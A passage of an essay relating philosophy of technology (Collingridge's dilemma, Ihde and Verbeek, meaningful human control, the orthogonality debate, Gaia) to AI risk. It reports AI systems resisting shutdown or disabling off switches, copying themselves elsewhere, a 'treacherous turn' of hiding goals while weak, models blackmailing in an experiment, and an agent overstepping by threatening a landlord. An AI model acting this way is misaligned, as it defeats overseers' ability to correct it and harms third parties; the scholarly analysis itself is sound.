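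The mathematics is unreliable. According to one of the main theorems, safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume among all possible systems, so a random search would never find one. But the proof assumes that a system's safety margin changes smoothly with its internal settings. Any system with more than the required margin must then be surrounded by a small region of safe systems, which has volume. Yao also presents a simulation as support for the theorem, in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) counted as safe, though under a looser definition of safety than the theorem's. Yao acknowledges using language models to develop the proofs and says that a computer check of the main theorems was still in progress.

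Even if the proofs were sound, they would not formalise Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge thought that knowledge arrives late, whereas in Yao's model it becomes harder to obtain as capability grows. The model also has no cost of change, so it leaves out entrenchment. And Yao treats a system as unsafe until someone has proved it safe for every possible input, which is the justificationist demand that Collingridge rejected. He would have asked how much damage an undetected error could do and how quickly people could undo it.

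In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) state the dilemma in one sentence and pair it with the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to fall behind technology. Their tool scores AI policies on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It does not score how easily a policy can be reversed, although they warn elsewhere that detailed rules can freeze early assumptions into law.

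Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, come closer to Collingridge. They point out that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. They find such rules in the EU's AI Act, especially in its regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision before selling them. If a serious danger appears, the authorities can suspend or end the test. This makes mistakes easy to correct before a system reaches the market. Sandboxes help less with mistakes that become visible only when millions of people use the system, which is when Collingridge's problem of control begins.

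Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, cite Genus and Stirling as well as Collingridge. They propose a series of checks, any of which could block a system's release, followed by monitoring and quick withdrawal if the system goes wrong. Quick withdrawal fits Collingridge's approach. But their first check is a set of probability forecasts of the risks, made before training begins, and he thought such forecasts were worthless at that stage.

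Five texts are too few to measure a whole literature, but they suggest why Collingridge's remedy is so easily left out. The dilemma is compatible with almost any position, from support for early regulation to the claim that alignment is impossible. The remedy is much more specific. It would favour smaller models, shorter projects and less capital, and give people outside the companies a veto, which few AI developers want.

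### Two meanings of "corrigible"

AI safety researchers also use the word "corrigibility", but they apply it to machines. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system cooperates when its developers try to change it or switch it off, even though its goal gives it a reason to resist. It does not deceive them, keeps safety mechanisms such as the off switch working or reports that they are broken, and ensures that any system it builds can be corrected too.

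It is difficult to design an AI system that will let people switch it off. A system that values only its task has a reason to disable its off switch, as Bostrom argued. If its designers give it a large reward for being switched off, it has a reason to get someone to press the switch. Soares and his colleagues examined a compromise in which the system expects the same reward whether or not it is switched off, so it has no reason to block the switch or to get it pressed. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and it might create a helper program without one. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined solved the whole problem.

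There is no known link between Soares and his colleagues' use of "corrigible" and Collingridge's. It is an old word for anything that people can correct, and they could easily have chosen it independently. The ideas also differ. Collingridge described decisions that people fail to correct because of cost, competition, secrecy or overconfident experts, while Soares and his colleagues described an agent that might itself interfere with the people who want to correct it.

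A society could have either kind without the other. A hospital might rely so heavily on an obedient AI system that it could not switch it off safely. A company might have a spare system ready to replace a disobedient one, but find that the disobedient one had copied itself elsewhere. Developers who want to be able to undo a mistake therefore need both a system that accepts correction and customers who can manage without it. They also need to notice the mistake, which Collingridge's definition includes. An off switch does not help them do this, and a system that never resists being switched off could still hide its errors.

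How a company releases a model also affects how easily it can correct mistakes. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can usually return to an earlier version within hours, but one that publishes the model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. In Collingridge's terms, publishing the weights is the much less corrigible decision, however well the model behaves.

### When nobody can correct the mistake

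The control horn assumes that somebody discovers the harm and wishes it had been possible to act sooner. After an extinction, nobody would be left to discover it. Grey and Segerie write that for existential risks "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition", though they do not relate this to their box on Collingridge. If a loss of control is sudden and permanent, people go straight from not knowing to being unable to act, without a period in which correction is expensive but still possible.

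Suppose that, in the invented example, a harmful technology would do 10,000 units of damage instead of 100. With the rigid design, the regulator should now change the technology in year 0, without any evidence, because the expected loss is 60, against at least 70 for any later decision. With the flexible design, the expected loss from waiting until year 4 is still only 5, provided that the correction works. If there is more than a 1.1% chance that it will fail, she should act at once here too. For a technology that might resist correction, flexibility is worth having only if it is almost certain to work when she needs it.

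But she would decide differently if she also set the benefits of a harmless technology at 10,000, because stopping it at once would then be about as bad as doing nothing. Two people can agree about every danger of AI and still disagree about when to act if one expects it to cure most diseases and the other expects a modest gain in office productivity.

For AI safety, Collingridge's remedy is more radical than his dilemma. Genus and Stirling report his view that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Liebert and Schmidt observe that if society took his criteria seriously, it might stop developing new technologies altogether. Applied only to AI systems that could permanently escape control, his rule would forbid building them until people knew how to correct them. This is close to the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development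 of superintelligence. His rule also sets a lower standard of proof for opponents of the technology, who need only show that a failure could not be undone, not that it is likely.

Croy's objection also applies to this use of the rule. If people know nothing about what a machine will do, they have no more reason to fear an irreversible disaster than to expect an irreversible benefit. Singling out superintelligence as the dangerous case requires the argument that capable systems with the wrong goals would seek power, which is the kind of prediction about an early-stage technology that Collingridge distrusted. A supporter of the halt can reply that the prediction is about a class of systems, and that knowing a mistake might be permanent requires much less foresight than knowing how a machine will behave. This reply is reasonable, but it will not persuade someone who thinks people could always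 switch the machine off.

The dilemma still applies to the smaller decisions that come before any point of no return. Developers choose how large a model to train, whether to connect it to the internet and how many customers to give it to. They can correct many of these choices, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it shelved a finished model before the public depended on it. But small failures may be a poor guide to large ones. Grey and Segerie describe the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and pursues other goals once it is strong enough. If that is possible, a long series of successful corrections could make people more confident just as correction was about to stop working.

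The full dilemma fits best if people lose control gradually. As companies and governments replaced workers and officials with AI, the people affected could see what was happening and object, but going back would become more expensive each year. In that case, Collingridge's advice to preserve alternatives is practical. A government could require hospitals and power companies to show every year that they can run for a week without their AI systems. It could do this without settling whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

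Continental philosophy offers a rule for the sudden case that Collingridge did not. Hans Jonas, who had studied under Heidegger, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, and that when it is at stake people should give more weight to forecasts of disaster than to hopeful ones. Genus and Stirling mention Jonas as an earlier writer on responsibility, but not as an influence on Collingridge. Jonas's rule would lead to much the same policy as a strict reading of Collingridge, but for a different reason. Collingridge advises against irreversible steps because people make mistakes, whereas Jonas rejects the gamble even at good odds.

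## Postphenomenology and the Dutch empirical turn applied to AI

In 1992 Hans Achterhuis, a philosopher at the University of Twente, edited a book about six thinkers: Günther Anders, Jacques Ellul, Arnold Gehlen, Martin Heidegger, Hans Jonas and Lewis Mumford. Jonas thought forecasts of disaster should outweigh hopeful ones. Five years later Achterhuis edited a sequel about six Americans: Albert Borgmann, Hubert Dreyfus, Andrew Feenberg, Donna Haraway, Don Ihde and Langdon Winner. Its Dutch title means "From steam engine to cyborg". The English version, *American Philosophy of Technology* (2001), had the subtitle *The Empirical Turn*, which became the name for the move from judging Technology as a whole to studying particular technologies. Cera, in *Beyond the Empirical Turn*, describes the American work as "post-Heideggerian and post-continental".

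### Two empirical turns

Achterhuis once followed Michel Foucault and the social critic Ivan Illich. In *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn* (2002), he explains that he came to think the older philosophers had used books as evidence about the world. Mumford claimed that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* had come true but supported this with other people's predictions. He wrote about underground cities and household robots "as if all these things really existed instead of only on paper".

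Achterhuis made a similar complaint about Foucault, who treated Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which guards can watch every inmate as a description of modern society. Achterhuis replied that a third of the people in big Dutch cities did not live at their registered address, so the state could hardly be watching everyone. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Foucault was mostly interested in how people learn to discipline themselves, and an inaccurate register is weak evidence about that.

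Brey (2010), in *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, lists three complaints against the classical philosophers of technology: that they were one-sidedly gloomy, that they described technology as an unstoppable force, and that they wrote so abstractly that they said little about any actual machine. Philosophers turned to STS case studies as a remedy, and Bruno Latour's attack on Heidegger was part of the same reaction.

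But Brey thinks there were two empirical turns. The American philosophers Achterhuis wrote about still wanted to know what technology does to society and human life. Kroes and Meijers (2000), in *The empirical turn in the philosophy of technology*, wanted philosophers to study engineering practice and describe it carefully before evaluating it. For example, they asked how an artefact's physical structure relates to its function. A philosopher who follows Achterhuis would study what happens to people who confide in a chatbot, while one who follows Kroes and Meijers might ask what "function" means for a system that engineers did not build for any one task.

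Achterhuis wanted to cut most ties to the classical thinkers, but Feenberg, the American he praised most, kept some of them. Feenberg, a former student of Herbert Marcuse, distinguishes two levels in any technology. On the first, engineers lift things out of their surroundings and reduce them to useful properties, which is what Heidegger and Marcuse objected to. On the second, the device has to fit into a society, where users and designers adapt it to other purposes. Feenberg thinks the classical critics were right about the first level but wrong to stop there, so he keeps their objection as half of his analysis.

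### Ihde's four relations

Edmund Husserl held that consciousness is always consciousness of something. Ihde, the founder of postphenomenology, added that a device often helps determine what a person is conscious of. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from Twente, sets out the four relations he distinguished. In his notation, the arrow points to whatever the person is attending to.

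- **Embodiment:** (human – technology) → world. People perceive through the device and hardly notice it, as with a microscope or a phone call.
- **Hermeneutic:** human → (technology – world). People read the device to learn about something else, as doctors do with a brain scan.
- **Alterity:** human → technology (world). People deal with the device itself, as with a cash machine or a robot.
- **Background:** human (technology / world). The device shapes people's surroundings without getting their attention, as central heating does.

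Ihde also thought that technologies have no essence, because the same object can be different things to different users. He called this multistability. The typewriter began as equipment for blind people and the telephone as equipment for people with hearing difficulties, and their users turned them into something else. Multistability contradicts Heidegger's claim that modern technology has one essence.

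Peter-Paul Verbeek, who also worked at Twente, developed the idea that people and the world they experience take shape together through technology. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) explains that, in his view, devices do not transmit a ready-made reality to a ready-made person. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which shows the fetus as an individual separate from its mother and lets doctors measure a fold at its neck to estimate the chance of Down's syndrome. So the fetus becomes a possible patient, and its parents become decision-makers, who must choose whether to have the scan and may then have to decide about further tests and an abortion.

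Verbeek concluded that people do not make moral choices independently of their devices, but he did not think this removed responsibility. He argued that designers should anticipate how a product will shape its users' choices. He also took from Foucault's late work on ethics the idea that users can try to influence how a product shapes them. He had dropped Heidegger's verdict on technology but still doubted, as continental philosophers had, that people are self-sufficient individuals who simply use tools.

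### A chatbot, then an agent left alone

All four relations can occur in one evening. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help because her landlord has refused to return her deposit. While she chats with it, she is in an alterity relation. When she reads its answer to find out what the law is, the relation is hermeneutic. If it polishes her letter and she thinks only of the landlord as she writes, the relation comes close to embodiment. She has a background relation with the software that files his reply in a folder.

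Of Ihde's four relations, the hermeneutic relation fits chatbots least well. A thermometer is worth reading because its reading depends on the temperature. A chatbot can cite a nonexistent law as confidently as a real one, and because it also converses, the user may trust it as she would trust an adviser. Some philosophers think the four categories need revising in any case. Nørskov, in *Revisiting Ihde's fourfold "technological relationships"*, uses examples from robotics to argue that alterity and background relations can be reduced to embodiment and hermeneutic relations.

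Now suppose the tenant tells an AI agent to get the deposit back and goes to bed. Overnight it emails the landlord, files a claim with a court and threatens to report him to the tax office. While it works, she perceives nothing through it and reads nothing from it. The background relation is the closest match, but the agent, unlike central heating, contacts other people. The landlord is in an alterity relation with the agent and may believe he is dealing with her. In the morning she reads the agent's own log of what it did.

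In 2008 Verbeek added a relation for devices that have a direction of their own, human → (technology → world). This suits the agent better, since the second arrow can stand for what it does to the landlord. But if the landlord also has an agent, the two systems may negotiate with each other, and nobody may experience any of it until a judge reviews the exchange. Ihde and Verbeek classify the ways in which people experience the world, so an exchange that nobody experiences falls outside their scheme. Actor-network theory (ANT) does not have this gap, because its actors need not experience anything.

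*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) proposes a different extension. In Ihde's examples a device reveals something about the world, but a conversation with a language model also reveals the computer itself, as a calculator, a simulator, a collaborator or a messenger, depending on what the user says. Multistability already covers much of this. The difference is speed, since the telephone took years to become something new and a computer running a language model can do so after a single sentence from the user. English translations of Heidegger made the word "disclosure" familiar, but the paper uses it for a way of working with software, without his alarm about technology.

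*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) examines autobiographies that language models generate and looks for politics in a relation that seems to involve only one person and a machine. This answers the common criticism that postphenomenology, by focusing on single users, leaves out the companies behind the product.

An experiment from outside the field supports Verbeek's central claim. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five shifted people's moral judgements, and that participants underestimated its influence. This complicates alignment, because developers cannot simply find out what users value and make a system serve those values if the system helps to form them. Some safety researchers already worry about AI that manipulates people's preferences, but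 there is no sign that they got the idea from Verbeek.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher who taught at Twente before moving to Vienna, has drawn more directly on French philosophy. In 2023 he and David Gunkel argued that the debate about ChatGPT relies on an old contrast between reality and appearance, in which people really write and the machine only seems to. They used Jacques Derrida's method of deconstruction to question this contrast. Their argument may help universities think about authorship, but an alignment researcher would find the contrast hard to give up, because a main fear in the field is that a model will only appear to share its developers' goals.

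### Who controls the agent

The Dutch work closest to AI safety is about control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" since about 2013 without saying exactly what they meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use.

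They adapted these conditions from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A compulsive thief who would take a watch even with a policeman standing beside him does not meet this condition. When the idea is applied to machines, a soldier who approves each target after a two-second glance may have less meaningful control than the designers of a system that reliably holds fire when civilians appear.

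The tenant's agent fails the tracking condition if she would never have threatened anyone and the agent could not take her scruples into account. It is less clear whether it meets the tracing condition, because she gave the instruction but did not foresee the threat, and the engineers who trained the agent had never heard of her landlord. It would be easy to hold her responsible, but doing so would not give her any control.

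Tracking resembles alignment, since both require a system to act on what people care about. It also shares alignment's weakness of giving designers a goal without a method, so if alignment is very hard for capable systems, tracking will be just as hard. Tracing requires a person who has to answer for the result, which technical alignment research usually leaves out. Most known uptake of these ideas is in work on weapons and self-driving cars rather than catastrophic risk.

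In *A new control problem?* (2022), written while he was at Utrecht, Nyholm objects that Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell write as if more control over AI were always better. He argues that controlling other people is often wrong, while self-control is a virtue and may be good in itself. His example is the humanoid robot that Elon Musk presented in 2021, which Musk promised would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm does not object to controlling AI systems that are plainly tools. But the more a robot resembles a person, the more a wish to control it completely resembles a wish to dominate a person, which he thinks is at least "in poor taste". If people could instead regard an AI system as an extension of their own agency, controlling it might count as self-control.

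The objection is weak when the risk is extinction, because survival matters much more than avoiding bad taste. Parents and surgeons also exercise a great deal of control over other people without doing wrong. His account of control is more useful to safety researchers. He separates five aspects: whether a thing follows one's wishes, and whether one understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust. A poor driver, for example, may control a car only in good weather. The sleeping tenant can in principle stop her agent, but she is not monitoring it and probably does not understand it.

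### Orthogonality and the readers of LessWrong

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon, both then at Eindhoven, examined the argument that AI poses an extinction risk. They reduced it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They accepted both premises but argued that "intelligence" means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, in the first and instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal, in the second. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

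They then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a more intelligent being should be able to do the same. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because a program that plays Go better than any human is no threat as long as it considers nothing beyond the board.

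Müller and Cannon imagined a much improved version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which would have to look beyond the game to become dangerous. Under the standard argument, it can think that bribing its opponent or killing all humans would help it win, but apparently not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They saw no reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third. They considered the defences that no goal is better than any other and that a machine might see what is right without being moved to do it, but thought each would need its own argument. They also warned that they could be wrong, and said that existential risk was worth investigating because so much is at stake.

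Safety researchers did answer this paper. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on alignment at Oxford, had commented on a draft. After publication, Cannon posted a summary on LessWrong and asked for criticism, and the thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, drew long, detailed replies. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about extinction think a superintelligence could escape control, not that it certainly would. Müller and Cannon's side conceded that certainty might not be required.

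The same reader attacked the list of forbidden thoughts. He asked Cannon to imagine being certain that everyone around him was an unconscious simulation, and that the real human race would be tortured forever unless white won a particular game of Go. Cannon would still understand the thought that some things matter more than the game, but he would dismiss it. A second reader, who believes in objective moral truths, similarly concluded that a machine might discover that making paper clips is wrong, and that this would not by itself make it stop.

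This is a good answer, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have and doesn't limit what it can think. Anthropic's blackmail experiment also gives the answer some support, since some models acted against their own stated objections. But it addresses only part of the objection. If an advanced system could revise its goals, both those who argue that AI will cause extinction and those who expect it to become more ethical would need to say in which direction its goals would change.

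The orthogonality thesis also has critics within the movement. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an intelligent system could in theory lack good motives, but objects that people use this possibility to support a much stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is. The post may not have been influenced by Müller and Cannon, but it suggests that safety researchers were open to this kind of criticism.

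### Different traditions in the same country

The three studies of control and orthogonality belong to the analytic study of technology, not to postphenomenology. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven begin with the debate on free will, Nyholm with the value of control, and Müller and Cannon with the validity of an argument. Müller and Cannon also cite the work on responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza, who supplied the conditions for meaningful human control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* presents the analytic study of technology separately from the concerns of philosophers in the humanities.

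The empirical turn did influence the Delft work, but more through its engineering branch. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* presents its conditions as design requirements, which engineers can use without reading any philosophy. It also fits the next step Brey (2016) called for in *Constructive Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation*, a "societal turn" from analysing technology to helping improve it.

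Müller and Cannon's paper, the one Dutch paper that safety researchers are known to have debated in detail, owes the least to continental philosophy. No comparable debate is known about Ihde's human-technology relations or Verbeek's account of moral choice. The most likely reason is that Müller and Cannon set out the researchers' own argument and said which step failed. A safety researcher may agree with Verbeek that ultrasound scans change what parents have to decide, and see nothing to respond to.

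### Systems that nobody has built

Postphenomenologists study technologies that people use, but superintelligence does not exist, so they seem to have nothing to observe. Achterhuis's criticism of Mumford does not condemn everyone who writes about machines that exist only on paper, though it might seem to. Mumford said that the dystopia had already arrived, which one can check by looking around, whereas Bostrom says that something might happen, and nobody can refute that by pointing out that it has not happened yet.

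Postphenomenologists are also not the only ones who prefer to study what exists. In a passage from his book on robots, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Humans and Robots*, Nyholm writes that for now it is more pressing to ask how people should behave around robots that exist or soon will. That is a reasonable way to divide up work, as long as nobody concludes from it that the more distant machines are harmless.

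Verbeek and Olya Kudina gave the best reply in a 2019 article on the Collingridge dilemma. They argued that the dilemma is harder than Collingridge thought, because a technology can also change the values by which people judge it. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, when few people had worn them. The participants were already working out what privacy would mean around such a device. Kudina and Verbeek called for modest anticipation, based on people's early encounters with a technology rather than on scenarios of the distant future.

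The same method would work for AI agents. Researchers could follow people who have just started delegating work to agents, and record how often they read the logs in the first week and the sixth month and what they come to regard as adequate supervision. If most people stop checking, that is evidence about how people gradually lose control.

The method is much weaker against deception. Postphenomenologists describe how technologies appear to the people who live with them, and a system that hides its goals would appear to be working well, so users' reports would be reassuring until it was too late. The method is better applied here to the safety researcher's instruments. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* takes a similar approach to cybersecurity, treating the models that analysts use to estimate risk as devices that shape what they see. A safety researcher who reads a test score is in a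 hermeneutic relation with an AI system, much like a doctor reading a scan, and can ask which kinds of behaviour the test could never show.

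## Gaia, the Anthropocene and human extinction by AI

Since about 2000, the combined effect of people's machines on the planet has led several STS scholars and philosophers to return to the large questions that the empirical turn had set aside, including how the human world might end. They wrote mainly about the climate and mentioned AI only in passing, but they developed an idea of catastrophe that differs from Nick Bostrom's, and some recent work on AI risk has moved towards it.

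### The Anthropocene and Gaia

In 2000 the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name Anthropocene for a geological epoch in which human activity alters the whole Earth. It would follow the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate in which people built cities and states. Crutzen and Stoermer dated its beginning to the Industrial Revolution, though Crutzen later leaned towards the nuclear tests of the twentieth century. In 2024 geologists voted against making it an official epoch, but the word remains common outside geology.

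James Lovelock, an English chemist, and Lynn Margulis, an American microbiologist, put forward the Gaia hypothesis in the early 1970s. As West (2021) explains in *Gaia and COVID*, they proposed that living things unconsciously keep the planet fit for life through a system of feedback. Lovelock and Andrew Watson later showed how this could work with Daisyworld, a simple model of a planet whose sun slowly brightens and where only black and white daisies grow.

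1. While the sun is weak, black daisies do better because they absorb heat. They spread, and the planet warms.
2. As the sun strengthens, white daisies do better because they reflect heat and stay cool. They spread, and the planet stops warming.
3. The temperature therefore stays nearly constant for a long time, although no daisy is trying to control it.
4. Eventually the sun is too strong even for white daisies. They die out, nothing reflects the heat any longer, and the temperature jumps.

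Latour thought Lovelock and Margulis's work as important as Galileo's. He made Gaia the subject of the lectures on natural religion that he gave in Edinburgh in 2013 and later published as *Facing Gaia*. According to the Portobello Bookshop's listing for the book, he argued that readers had misunderstood Lovelock by turning Gaia into a single organism, a giant thermostat or a goddess. In the lecture *Gaia is not a Figure of Totality*, Latour summed up his reading as "Connectivity without holism", meaning that organisms make the planet habitable by changing one another's surroundings, without any higher whole directing them.

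Isabelle Stengers, a Belgian philosopher who trained as a chemist, published *In Catastrophic Times* in French in 2009 and in English in 2015. She thinks Lovelock "perhaps went a step too far" when he credited Gaia with the stability of a healthy organism. She calls Gaia "the one who intrudes" because physical processes that people had taken for granted now disrupt their lives, without malice or interest in how they respond. Gaia is in no danger, because the microbes will survive. Stengers therefore thinks it makes no sense to fight Gaia or to try to save her. In her view, people have to struggle against what provoked Gaia. She identifies this as capitalism in Marx's sense, a machine that "doesn't think or hesitate".

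In "The Climate of History" (2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that in the Anthropocene historians could no longer keep human history apart from natural history, because human beings had become a geological agent. He wrote that nuclear war would have followed from a conscious decision by the powerful, whereas climate change is an unintended effect of what people do, and only scientific analysis reveals it as the work of a species. He also saw a difficulty in thinking of humanity this way, since nobody experiences being a species.

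### What Danowski and Viveiros de Castro say about the Singularity

The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro quote Chakrabarty's contrast in *Há mundo por vir?* (2014), published in English as *The Ends of the World* (2017). They survey stories about the end of the world in films, novels, philosophy and Amazonian myth, and sort many of them into those where the world continues without people and those where people continue without a world.

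Danowski and Viveiros de Castro put the technological Singularity in the second group. They describe the version associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which the processing power of the world's computers overtakes that of all human brains within about twenty years. Biology and technology then merge, people copy their minds into new bodies, and death becomes optional. They compare this to the Rapture and joke that everything will then be human or, as the more malicious would say, Californian. They add that technology, ironically, would finally turn people into the makers of worlds that Heidegger took them to be. Their more serious objection is that believers in the Singularity hardly ask whether the planet's limits will leave them enough time to reach it.

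Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call the Singularity a myth, by which they mean a way of speaking that is indifferent to whether its content is empirically true, so the label does not show that the Singularity is false. They contrast the Singularity with Amazonian myths in which everything was human at first and some of these first people later became animals, plants and rivers. In an extract published as *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), they write that this runs in "the opposite direction to that of the myth of technological Singularity". The Amazonian peoples they describe place the great transformations in the past and try to keep the world steady, while Kurzweil wants to speed up the next one.

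In the Singularity they describe, the superior machine mind still serves human purposes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year as their book, is about the fear that such a mind might not. Their criticism therefore applies to Kurzweil's optimism but hardly at all to the argument about extinction.

### Five differences from Bostrom

In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" before its time, or ruin for good most of its chances of a desirable future. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes this definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The writers on Gaia disagree with Bostrom about when the catastrophe happens, who suffers it, whether people can escape it, what is lost, and how much to rely on prediction.

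Bostrom treats the catastrophe as a future event, and the philosopher Toby Ord holds that it must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Danowski and Viveiros de Castro describe environmental disaster as a process "already ongoing", and Latour located its causes largely in the past. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro also quote Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had studied under Heidegger and wrote after Hiroshima that the absence of a future had already begun. In Verso Books' *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro*, the theorist McKenzie Wark calls indigenous peoples "those whose world has already ended". In *Counter-apocalyptic beginnings*, Savransky (2021) objects that stories about the Anthropocene confuse the end of a Euro-American way of living off the Earth with the end of everything.

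Part of this disagreement is over words. Bostrom reserves his term for losses from which nobody could ever recover. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he described a breakdown of global civilisation that people could repair as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Someone could accept his definition and still think the conquest of the Americas was one of the worst things that ever happened. But the definition affects priorities, because under it, a small chance of extinction ranks above the certain destruction of a people.

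The same remark treats "mankind" as a single subject with its own history. Stengers thinks that talk of the Anthropocene encourages this habit, and calls the "Man" who is supposed to take responsibility for the planet "a troubling abstraction". Danowski and Viveiros de Castro write that the crisis calls into question "the very idea of a human species", since many of the peoples it threatens did nothing to cause it. Latour contrasted "Humans", by which he meant the moderns, with the "Earthbound", who accept that they depend on the Earth. These objections are strong when the question is who caused a danger or who should decide about it, but weaker when the question is who would die. If a hostile superintelligence built by a few companies killed everyone, "humanity" would still be an accurate name for the victims.

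Expansion into space divides the two sides more clearly. Bostrom treats it more as a large part of what people stand to lose than as an escape route. In his 2013 paper he calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 100 million lives. If people or digital minds settled other star systems, the number would be vastly larger. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro write that people once believed they were destined for "a vast sidereal ocean" and now find themselves "thrown back at the harbor whence we started". They may be right about the next few centuries, but Bostrom's argument works with the 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth alone.

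The two sides also differ on what would be lost. Stengers is concerned about "the innumerable living species that we are dragging into the catastrophe" and about the ways people might live and cooperate. In her view there are "many manners of dying, some being more ugly than others", so how a civilisation ends matters even if nobody can save it. Kasirzadeh reads Bostrom's definition as covering all sentient beings, but its term "intelligent life" leaves out most animals and could include machines. Under that definition, human extinction might not be a catastrophe if our machines went on to build a splendid civilisation. Kasirzadeh deliberately writes about "humanity" instead.

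Bostrom and Stengers are closer on prediction than they seem. Bostrom argues that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", so people need foresight. Stengers relies on climate models and satellite observations and praises the scientists who raised the alarm, although she says her book is "neither a book of prophecy nor a survival guide". She resists asking experts to define the response as well. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro likewise defend environmentalists against the charge of playing Cassandra by pointing out that Cassandra was right. A defender of AI warnings could say the same, but nobody has measurements of a superintelligence like those climate scientists have of the process they are predicting.

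Stengers's most useful idea for the AI debate is probably the "infernal alternative", a choice that someone has set up so that refusing a bad option seems to lead to a worse one. Her example is geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate. She expects its promoters to say "either it's us, your saviors, or it's the end of the world". AI companies that worry about extinction often argue similarly that they must build powerful systems because less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. Stengers would ask who created the race and who profits from it. The companies may be right about their rivals, but her question is a reason to look for the option they leave out, such as the international halt to superintelligence that some people already want.

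### Lovelock's machines

Lovelock's *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, is a good test of whether thinking in terms of Gaia leads to a particular view of AI. Lovelock expected the Anthropocene to give way to an age of electronic beings, which he called cyborgs. They would design and improve themselves, think perhaps 10,000 times faster than people, and see people roughly as people see plants. He did not think this had to be a disaster.

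1. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and Earth stays cool largely because living things remove carbon dioxide from the air and help in other ways.
2. Electronic beings could stand more heat than people can, but a planet with oceans becomes dangerous for them too if its surface gets much above 50°C.
3. They will therefore want to keep Earth cool, whatever else they want.
4. The existing system of living things already does this, so they will preserve it, and people along with it.

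The third step resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that machines with different goals would all tend to seek power. Lovelock concluded instead that they would all look after the climate.

The weakest step in Lovelock's argument is the last one, that machines needing a cool planet would keep human beings. Plants and microbes cool the planet, but people have lately been warming it. A machine trying to keep the Earth cool could preserve the algae and forests without preserving people. It might also replace the forests with mirrors in orbit if these worked better. Lovelock half accepted this, since he expected electronic life to eventually take over the regulation of the planet and did not expect it to mourn people when they were gone.

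The third step also has a gap, which Daisyworld helps to explain. White daisies cool their planet because each daisy benefits immediately from reflecting heat. People also need a cool planet, but whoever burns coal gets the benefit while everyone shares the warming. Competing machines might each gain by using more energy, and together they could overheat a planet they all needed. Lovelock's hypothesis therefore supports the conclusion that machines would regulate the climate only if each machine also benefited directly from doing whatever cooled the planet.

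People who accept the Gaia hypothesis can still disagree about AI. Lovelock, who proposed it, agreed with Stengers that the Earth system does not exist for people's sake, but he found comfort in the thought that intelligence would outlast humanity. His view of what counts as a loss is therefore closer to Bostrom's definition of existential risk than to the views of the philosophers who took up his idea.

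### Catastrophe by accumulation

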